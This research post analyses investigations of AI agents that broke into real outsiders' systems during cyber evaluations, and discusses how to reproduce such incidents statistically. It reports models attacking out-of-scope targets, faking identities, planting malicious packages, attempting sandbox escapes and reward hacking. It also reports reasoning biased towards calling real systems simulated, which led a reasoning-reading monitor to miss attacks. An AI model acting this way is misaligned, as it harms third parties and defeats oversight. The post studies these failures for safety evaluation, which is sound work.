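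The condition with no clarifications isn't a copy of the incident either. The original summary called real people "personas" and used the word "sim" for parts of the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones before any of their experiments. They changed one line from saying that the maintainer was an AI agent to saying that the maintainer uses an AI coding tool.

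This strengthens the case against ignorance in one way, because Mythos 5 kept attacking after the researchers had removed its own misleading labels. But it doesn't test what role those labels played in July. A model that writes "persona" in its notes will reread the word after each compaction without the evidence that prompted it, and can come to treat a guess as a premise. To measure that effect, the researchers would need a condition that keeps the original wording.

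All of these runs also start from the same moment in one transcript, so UK AISI's 100 generated scenarios are better evidence about Mythos 5 in general.

### The model's arguments

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave reasons. They collected 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, from the answers of several models, and counted how often each occurred. These are some of Mythos 5's:

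| Argument that the maintainer is simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use such assistants |
| Machines in the exercise look up web services that the maintainer also uses | 86% | The services are common, and the lookups have no link to this maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Real developers often mention them |
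| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | It assumes that the attack is the intended solution |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model found the project by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Every model in this comparison gave some invalid arguments, but Mythos 5 gave the most. All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

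### Motivated reasoning and its rivals

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning favours conclusions that would make its current approach acceptable. They think the motive is to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to analyse. Mythos 5's reasoning errors all favoured convenient conclusions, and it made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain them.

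The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing for that conclusion had little need for bad arguments. A fairer test would use a case in which "real" is the wrong answer but would help the model do its task. Suppose an agent may use only live market data and has to decide whether a simulated price feed is live. If Mythos 5 invented reasons to call the feed live, its errors would favor the answer that let it do the task. If it insisted that the feed was simulated, it would look more like a model that suspects simulations everywhere.

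That second possibility has some support. In a hacking exercise, the designers have usually planted whatever the player finds, and a model with long practice at such exercises might expect this by default. The researchers also asked models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded the opposite. Because its task was to find the truth, Mythos 5 had less reason to prefer either answer. However, the investigation took place in a simulated environment, so it is unclear what a sensible model should have concluded.

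A fixed expectation can't easily explain why Mythos 5's answers changed as the attack went on. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned it after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete the exercise, and the more invalid arguments it gave. New evidence doesn't seem to have caused the change. Opus 5 reviewed the tool outputs and found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1.

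This drift is the best evidence for motivated reasoning, but momentum would also produce it. Each turn adds more attacking to the history, so the clarifications make up a smaller part of it. A model that infers from its own record that the target must be legitimate would drift in the same way, even if it had no stake in the outcome. Researchers could test whether the attacking matters by having the model do the same number of turns of harmless work before they question it. If its answers stayed correct, the drift would come from the attacking and not just the number of turns.

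A motive to complete the task also doesn't easily explain how Mythos 5 responded to one of the clarifications, which was that the attack couldn't reach the flag. A model trying only to get the flag should have looked for another route, but Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that had the full set of 16 clarifications and no prohibition. It may not have believed the clarification, which would again be motivated reasoning, or it may just have been following the plan.

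Or perhaps the model could have recognised the harm but didn't think about it. Nothing in the middle of a long technical task raises the issue the way a direct question does. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The rest contained no written reasoning about harm, so there is no reasoning to call motivated. Anthropic's early warning may have worked so well because it raised the issue before the model had committed to a course of action. An experiment could test whether the model overlooked the harm by leaving its answer to the direct question in its history and letting it continue. If it attacks just after writing that the attack would harm a real person, it can't have overlooked the harm.

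We can't tell from the written reasoning which of these explanations is right. The catalogued bad arguments come from the model's answers to questions, and a model may make up an answer on the spot that played no part in its earlier actions. A preliminary look at the chain of thought behind those answers found similar errors, but the chain of thought may not reflect what drives the model's actions either. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both sources come from the model under investigation and that they have no clear way to verify them. Their edits also give a reason to doubt the model's stated reasons, because the attack continued even when clarifications removed several details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence of a simulation.

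UK AISI is more tentative still about where the tendency comes from. It suggests that training may have rewarded reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported it. It also suggests that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would explain why Mythos 5 answered correctly but acted badly. Both ideas fit the results, but UK AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

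The evidence against ignorance as the explanation is much stronger, because it comes from what Mythos 5 did rather than how it explained itself. It kept attacking even when it had notes that let it answer correctly, so a lack of information about the maintainer can't be the whole reason it persisted. That lack may still be part of why the attack began. The drop from 83% to 13% suggests that either missing a fact or not thinking about harm mattered at that stage.

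## When do similar failures have the same cause?

Models can take the same action for different reasons, and a remedy for one reason may not address another. In 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders in UK AISI's cyber evaluations and in Anthropic's own, and both times it described real systems as simulated. These failures look similar to each other, to the Hugging Face attack and to many laboratory runs, but they may not all have the same cause.

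### What a matching result is worth

Consider an invented case, with invented numbers. An agent attacks an outside company during a test. One investigator thinks the agent mistook the company for a fake. Another thinks it knew the company was real but assumed it had permission. A laboratory rebuilds the test, and the model attacks again. Suppose this result had a 60% chance of occurring if the agent was mistaken and a 50% chance if it assumed permission. Bayes' rule gives the new odds between the two explanations:

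odds after = odds before × P(result | mistake) / P(result | assumed permission)

The ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so someone who started with even odds should now put the probability of a mistake at 55%. The laboratory has therefore learned almost nothing about the cause of the behaviour by matching it.

The laboratory then adds proof that the company is real, and the model stops. Suppose a mistaken model would stop 60% of the time, and a model that assumed permission only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is now 12, which raises the probability of a mistake from 50% to 92%. Even someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a mistake should now put them at 3 to 1 in favour.

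Repeating the first experiment is of limited help in choosing between the explanations. If a mistake predicted an attack rate of exactly 60% and the other explanation predicted exactly 50%, then 60 attacks in 100 runs would favour a mistake by about 7.5 to 1. But nobody can derive such exact rates from "it mistook the company for a fake", and a flaw in the simulated tools could easily shift the rate by ten points.

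### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes Claude models breaking into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

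The same evaluation partner, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | It found no flag in about 1,800 actions, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | It attacked until the company's system stopped responding |
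| Mythos 5 | Its plan required publishing a malicious package on a public software registry | Simulated | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Part of the exercise, though never simulated | It used up its token budget |

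The Opus 4.7 row describes the most aggressive of four similar runs.

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to what the models had been told. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the program around the model.

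A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its July claim about what the models believed, because that claim relied on the models' own statements. Anthropic now thinks their reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

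The open connection was a common cause in the sense that a sealed environment would have protected the outsiders in all four cases, but it doesn't explain why a model attacked them. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Claude broke into a real organisation in only six of those runs.

The false statement about internet access doesn't seem to be necessary for the error either. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still described real people as simulated. The statement may still have made the error more likely in Anthropic's exercises.

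### Edits that separate the explanations

Anthropic restarted three of the transcripts with edits, much as UK AISI did with its own incident. The models responded to different things.

Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation. In reruns without an edit, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a years-old business barely changed the rate, at 67%. A banner on the company's system saying access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

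Comparing how a model responds to the record and the banner helps distinguish between the explanations. A model that thinks its target is fake should respond to the record, while one that assumes it has permission should respond to the banner. The operator's note is less informative, since almost any explanation predicts that a model will usually obey a direct prohibition.

The researchers added signs of a real production system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. They then added a more explicit line to a tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet. After that, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It apparently responded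 to proof that the system was real, but went ahead as long as it could still call the situation a simulation.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems, whereas the original model clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore. But the original usually took a view anyway, describing 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation.

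The internal research model did investigate at length whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was not. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of the researchers' reruns of this stage. When they reran it from the point where it had recognised the real company, it seldom stopped, and it never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a made-up one. It always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. This last test shows what the model does once it has reached that conclusion, but not how readily it would reach it.

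Authorisation had the largest effect on Opus 4.7's behaviour, certainty that the target was real affected Mythos 5's, and the internal model stopped once it began treating its target as real. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had applied identically worded edits to all three transcripts.

Replays with other models also suggest that the incidents don't all test the same weakness. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the history of each incident up to a harmful decision and let it take the next turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the Mythos 5 transcript, about half of the replays of the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost none of the replays of the internal model's transcript. If the incidents all tested one general weakness, Opus 5 should have responded more consistently, whether or not it had that weakness. However, a single turn continuing another model's history is a narrow test.

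The transcripts do have one pattern in common. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two transcripts. All three models may have tended to continue whatever they were doing and given whichever justification fitted the situation, in which case the failures would share a mechanism even though the stated reasons differed.

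The difference between the explanations matters because some safeguards depend on the model's reasons. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation had led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When the monitor was not shown the reasoning, it flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions too.

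### What failures can have in common

| What the failures share | What it can explain | What evidence would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Why agents could reach real systems | Configuration records and network logs show the same fault, and repairing it blocks the harm for every model |
| Task structure | Why agents looked for a forbidden route | The harm rate falls in each setting when the same model gets a solvable task or a way to give up |
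| Training pressure | Why a model favours such routes in many settings | Copies of one model, trained with and without the pressure, behave differently in each setting |
| Only a resemblance | Why the reports read alike | A change that prevents one failure leaves the other unaffected |

More than one row can apply. Anthropic's four incidents share infrastructure, and some of them probably share task structure as well.

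When developers share an evaluation partner, one fault can look like several. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents with Meta's and Google's models as further evidence that models from several developers attack real targets. Meta's incident involved a third-party cyber evaluation of its model Muse Spark 1.1, while Google's model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Anyone counting these as independent failures of containment should first check who built and configured the tests. If one partner had made the same mistake for several developers, there would be one fault to repair. The models would still have chosen to attack, but in exercises designed by one company, perhaps with similar obstacles and prompts.

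The best evidence about task structure comes from the internal research model. Anthropic edited its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In reruns that started when the model found that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In reruns that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the incident itself, but the command didn't work.

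The lack of a working exit is therefore a plausible common cause of these two incidents. It may not explain the other two, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still had approaches to try. Offering all the models the same exit at comparable points would test this.

### UK AISI's 100 scenarios

UK AISI's simulated scenarios share a task structure by design. In each of the 100 hacking challenges that Souly and colleagues generated, the target is specified, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from investigating a third party, through building an attack and creating a fake identity, to trying to deliver malicious code. They ran four models five times on each scenario, three models three times, and Opus 4.8 twice.

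Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each of eight models attempted delivery. They also classified the reasons models gave in their chain of thought when they didn't go through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
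| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models, from two developers, attempted delivery at least once, so the attack on the maintainer was not unique to one model or one exercise. Opus 4.8's rate may be an underestimate, since it reached its context limit in 153 of 200 runs.

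Behaviour alone can't identify a cause. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack wouldn't work, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that it would be wrong or out of scope. If these reasons explain the models' behaviour, GPT-5.5 would start to attack if the researchers made it easier, for example by removing the CAPTCHA that stopped many runs, and Opus 5.5 wouldn't. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that models held back by practical obstacles might attack more often where it is easier. They call the classification of reasons indicative, because many transcripts mix both and some are hard to interpret.

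The models also reasoned differently in the runs where they attacked. Mythos 5 reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in 40% of those runs and GPT-6 Astra in 99%. Failing to think about harm could therefore explain many of Mythos 5's attacks but almost none of Astra's. A prompt to consider outsiders might prevent some of Mythos 5's attacks, but it is less likely to help with Astra, which was already considering them.

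The hundred scenarios also aren't independent confirmations of one cause, because the same pipeline generated them all. The main set doesn't include matched versions in which the permitted route works, so the results can't show how much the failed attempts contributed to the unsanctioned actions. Souly and colleagues tested Astra in other scenarios that didn't begin with a summary of earlier work, and it still took unsanctioned actions, so such a summary isn't necessary for this behaviour. However, they had selected those scenarios for high rates of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol.

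The low rates of the newer Anthropic models have two possible causes of their own, better alignment and greater suspicion of an alignment test.

### Anthropic's replications

Anthropic built three environments inspired by incidents in its own version of Petri. The first is a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second is a set of ordinary software and data tasks that a model can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

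| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking results come from 150 runs, apparently for each model. Anthropic says the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor tries to bring out misbehaviour. The rates also aren't comparable with UK AISI's delivery rates, since creating a fake identity is enough to count here.

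Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 higher. More importantly, the two columns rank the models quite differently. For example, Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs but never tried to escape in the coding tasks. The rank correlation between the columns is 0, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. These figures don't support the idea that one general willingness to cross boundaries explains both columns, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

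In every harmful run of the hacking exercise that Anthropic reviewed, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but described the people or organisations as bots or actors.

This resembles the real incident, but it's weak evidence of the same biased reasoning, because an unbiased model could have written the same thing in a simulation. To detect the bias, the researchers would need to compare the model's conclusion during the run with how fresh copies judge the same evidence, as they did with the incident transcript. They say they didn't do this for the simulated runs.

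The third environment is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, not even Mythos 5. A ninth model, a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, attacked it in 38% of runs.

### The search for a cause in training

That variant comes from the most direct training experiment so far. Anthropic further trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. The original model didn't carry out the attack, so the extra training convincingly explains the difference. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of attack in a simulation.

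This evidence doesn't show that cheating in training caused the real incidents. OpenAI's internal model had a different training history. Mythos 5 also fits this explanation poorly, because it never attacked the simulated Hugging Face but had by far the worst record in the hacking exercise. Anthropic suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape. It says cheating in training isn't the only cause of its own or other companies' incidents.

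Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It ran each model 60 times in scenarios designed to bring it out, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. Earlier models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

Mythos 5 was therefore somewhat less biased on this measure than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, yet it did serious harm about four times as often in the hacking exercise. Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 may be more reckless, or it may just be better at completing attacks.

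The researchers then searched transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In about 2–4% of episodes, they found mildly biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these cases came from computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution.

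The model was right in those cases, because the websites and applications were simulated. Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may lead a model to assume it's in one whenever it's unsure. This could explain why Mythos 5 made the same claim in two evaluations that different organisations had set up.

Anthropic concludes that its training environments don't directly encourage the biased reasoning, because it didn't become more common during training. That is reasonable, but training might still encourage it indirectly by rewarding persistence in general. Persistence does little harm in a short task but a great deal in a run of nearly 1,900 actions with no permitted solution.

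Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 is more informative than the trend. Both started from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning. One received more alignment training, including impossible tasks on which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other became the released model.

| Version | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
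| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Copy with more alignment training | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

Anthropic included a few such tasks in an earlier version of Mythos 5 but chose a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

The comparison is good evidence that this training reduces biased reasoning in simulated scenarios. It is less certain evidence about the incidents, because the researchers measured biased reasoning rather than attacks on outsiders, and a model that reasons more honestly might still attack. The released model's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which could account for some of the difference unless the other copy had the same penalty. A model that has learned not to ask questions may be less likely to check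 whether a target is in scope. Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

### One model in two incidents

Mythos 5 is the best case for a shared cause. UK AISI and Anthropic investigated it in different evaluations, and their results agree in several ways. Mythos 5 used poor arguments to call real targets simulated. As each attack went on, it became less likely to admit that the targets were real or that it might do harm. Evidence that the targets were real changed its answers more than its actions, but an explicit instruction usually stopped it.

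One result differed between the two sets of runs. A statement that the host was on the live internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package in Anthropic's reruns, but the model continued in all 25 UK AISI runs whose notes contained a similar statement. Anthropic restarted the model before it had committed to its plan, while UK AISI restarted it after the attack had begun, so it may have continued because it was already carrying out the attack. Making identical edits at matching points in both transcripts would test this explanation.

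METR can do this because both organisations have agreed to give it access for an independent review. Its other recent work on Anthropic is separate from that review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic as separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

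## What follows when an incident does not reproduce, or does so only after a long search?

Two teams rebuilt the attack on Hugging Face and got nearly opposite results. In Slocum and colleagues' hand-built hacking challenge, models attempted forbidden hacking in almost every run. In Anthropic's simplified version, none of the eight ordinary models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both. The teams counted different things, since Slocum and colleagues included any out-of-scope hacking. Even so, anyone who read only one result could easily conclude too much from it.

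A null result, in which the harm never occurs, does not establish that the report was wrong or that models have become safe, though people may read it that way. They may also make the opposite mistake, taking harm that occurs only after hundreds of attempts to mean that the report was right or that models are unsafe.

### What zero harmful runs rule out

Suppose a model does no harm in 15 runs. Its true harm rate could still be well above zero, and Wang and colleagues use a Wilson interval to estimate how far. If the true rate is p, the share of harmful runs among n runs typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. The interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. Here that share is zero, so the highest rate in the interval satisfies:

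p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives:

p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The upper bound is therefore about 20% after 15 harmless runs and 11% after 30. As a check, a model that does harm in 20% of runs would produce 15 harmless runs in a row only about 3.5% of the time.

In ROGUE-AI, the 15 sessions usually consist of three from each of five models, so the upper bound applies to the models' average rate of harm. If one model did harm half the time and the other four never did, the average would be 10%, and all 15 sessions would be harmless one time in eight. For a single model with three harmless sessions, the upper bound on its rate of harm is 56%.

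Readers can't interpret a failure to reproduce an incident without knowing the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero cases, because of rounding. For example, Wang and colleagues' main table gives 0% for GPT-5.6-luna's control sessions, although harm occurred in 1 of 549.

Anthropic also reports its zero results for Hugging Face as percentages. The variant trained to exploit flawed scoring attacked in 38% of runs, with an error bar consistent with a sample of 50. If the other eight models had 50 runs each, the upper bound on each model's attack rate would be about 7%.

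That variant also makes Anthropic's null result more informative, because it shows that a model can carry out the attack in this environment if it tries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls such a model a positive control. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the tested model avoided the harm or the test made it impossible.

### Failures too rare for the laboratory

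If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, 30 runs will miss it 99.7% of the time. Kaur calculates that 520 trials, the size of a widely used safety benchmark, would miss it 94.9% of the time, and that reducing the chance of a miss below 5% would take 29,956 trials. A product that completes a million runs would still produce about 100 such failures.

Null results are much more useful for common failures than for rare ones. Seeing no harm in 520 independent trials favours a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but barely distinguishes a rate of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

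In its July review, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 520 of those runs would have had about a 98% chance of missing all six. But four of the six were runs of an exercise whose fictional target shared a real company's name, and in Anthropic's reruns the model usually acted against that company again. The failure was rare mainly because few runs put the model in such a situation.

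Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure the risk of each prompt separately. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers n prompts once each, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 kinds of task. It does harm 10% of the time in one of them and never in the others, so its average rate across all 1,000 is 1 in 10,000. Researchers who run each task once have a 90% chance of seeing no harm, but if they run the dangerous task 30 times, they have about a 96% chance of seeing harm at least once.

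Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each prompt in a small set is to elicit a behavior, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They worked with Claude models from 2024 and mostly calculated the probability of particular text directly. Researchers can't do that for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, so they would have to rerun each situation many times to estimate how likely the behavior is.

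An incident report points researchers to a dangerous situation, so 30 harmless runs of a faithful reproduction provide more evidence about that situation than 30 runs of assorted tasks would. But the reproduction may lack whatever made the situation dangerous.

### Why a rebuild may produce no harm

In the main runs of ROGUE-AI, 51 of the 108 rebuilds produced no harm in the incident condition. Wang and colleagues' work illustrates several possible reasons for a null result.

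| Reason | Example | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model has changed | Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated a mistaken $441,000 wallet transfer that the five current models avoided | Run the original model, or one from the same period |
| The report is wrong | The deleted Swedish television season, which the broadcaster attributed to human error | Check a primary source before building |
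| A detail is missing | Some data leaks needed a product that automatically displays images in the agent's reply | Find out how the product behaved and restore the detail |
| The run is too short | Three rebuilds produced harm once the agent had more turns | Allow more turns |
| A safety filter intervened | Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in the incident condition of 30 rebuilds with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Count blocked runs separately |

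Blocked runs can distort the harm rate whether researchers count them or not. Wang and colleagues left out the 30 rebuilds that a filter blocked and found harm in 12% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's remaining incident sessions. Those sessions may not be representative, because the filter probably blocks the rebuilds that look most like attacks. Counting the blocked rebuilds as harmless would have given a rate of about 8%, but a blocked run only shows how the filter responded and leaves open what the model would have done.

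An agent may also never come across the hazard. In 12 rebuilds of attacks that planted instructions for an agent to read, the five models did harm in 2 of 180 sessions. But the planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. The other 58 sessions don't show whether the model would have resisted the attack.

Wang and colleagues' nearest equivalent to a positive control is a cheap model that they tell to follow every instruction it reads. Its runs raised a warning for 44 of the 51 rebuilds that showed no harm, but for only 6 of the 55 that were supported or suggestive. A warning appears to mean that even this model did no harm, which suggests a problem with the rebuild but doesn't prove one. Older or weaker models later did harm in 23 of the 51 with the build unchanged, so at least 16 of the 44 warnings were for rebuilds in which harm was possible.

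Wang and colleagues say that a failed replication doesn't show that a report is false. For example, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records in the simulated Replit incident, although the real deletion is beyond dispute.

### How ROGUE-AI reached 89%

Wang and colleagues put the 51 rebuilds through a repair loop. Language-model agents read the transcripts and judge whether the model or the build prevented the harm. If the model prevented it, older and weaker models run the same rebuild. If the build prevented it, another agent may remove something that isn't in the report, allow more turns, or restore a detail from the report. The control receives the same change. The loop continues until a model does harm or no permitted change remains.

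The loop produced harm in 39 of the 51 rebuilds. The headline figure includes both these and the rebuilds that had already produced harm in the main runs.

| Result | Rebuilds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Supported in the main runs | 32 | 32 (30%) |
| Suggestive in the main runs | 23 | 55 (51%) |
| Harm in the main runs, but no control | 2 | 57 (53%) |
| Recovered with older or weaker models | 23 | 80 (74%) |
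| Recovered after changes to the build | 16 | 96 (89%) |

A rebuild counts as reproduced if at least one incident session ends in harm. In 96 of 108 rebuilds (89%), some model did the reported harm at least once in some version of the build. The five current models did so in only 18–33% of incident sessions, so the 89% doesn't mean that agents usually do the harm. The main runs gave statistical support to the blamed hazard in only 30% of the rebuilds, so it also doesn't mean that 89% of the reports named the right cause.

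Wang and colleagues conclude that the 23 rebuilds that reproduced their incidents with older or weaker models show mistakes that current models no longer make. It would be safer to say that current models make them less often, because 15 harmless sessions are consistent with an average harm rate of up to 20%. A weak model may also reach the same outcome for a different reason. For example, Llama-3.1-8B might send the wrong amount because it is bad at arithmetic, even if something else misled the original agent.

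Of the 16 incidents recovered after changes, eight depended on product details that the reports had left out, although the stated rule allows only details in the report. The added details may be accurate, but the builders chose them after seeing a null result and stopped once they got harm. Even if the true harm rate were 2% per session, four rounds of 15 sessions would produce at least one harmful session about 70% of the time.

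The controls provide some protection against lucky finds. In each of five of the repaired rebuilds, GPT-4.1-mini did harm in 5 to 10 of 10 incident sessions, while there was none in the 100 control sessions. Those results are far too consistent to be luck.

Twelve rebuilds never produced harm. Seven involve destructive commands or cloud services, and their reports include little about what the agent had seen beforehand. Three others are based on models leaving their evaluation environments, and nothing in those tasks gave the agent a reason to take the reported step. In the last two, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the planted requests as attacks and refused them.

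One of the twelve incidents was an outage at Amazon Web Services. Press reports blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, for deleting an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The null result can't settle that dispute, because the builders of the simulation had to guess what led up to the deletion.

### Success after an automated search

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether an automated search could find the four behaviours behind the Hugging Face incident. They built the search on Petri. The auditor received a general description of a behaviour, with little or no information about the incident, and invented a new scenario for each attempt. GLM 5.2 was both auditor and target, and Opus 4.8 judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

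The search produced all four behaviours. Asking other agents for help took by far the most attempts and accounted for most of the cost. It had also been the hardest behaviour to produce by hand.

The researchers then ran the attempts in waves. Before each wave, a reviewer model read the previous transcripts and suggested what the auditors could try next. The researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning because the reviewer learns by trial and error from the transcripts, without any change to its weights. This method cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of producing a request for help by a factor of 2.2.

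Before release, this is useful for finding dangerous things a model might do. But the researchers wrote their descriptions after the incident. They acknowledge that testers would first have had to think of these behaviours, and that their method doesn't solve that problem.

A successful search shows that some situation can bring out the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs. The target was the same model in both searches, yet the second needed less than half as much computation. The success rate depends on the auditor's skill as well as the target's tendencies.

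Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of reproducing the incident, 3,000 attempts would still give a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once. Readers who learn only that the search succeeded can't tell whether the incident reproduces this rarely or more often.

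Success is also weak evidence about the tested model if the search would succeed with almost any model. If the search would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 85% of the time with a safe one, a success favours "dangerous" by only 1.06 to 1. Kaur adds that when each attempt builds on the last, the whole campaign counts as a single trial. This applies to the search in waves, but not to the first version, in which the attempts were independent.

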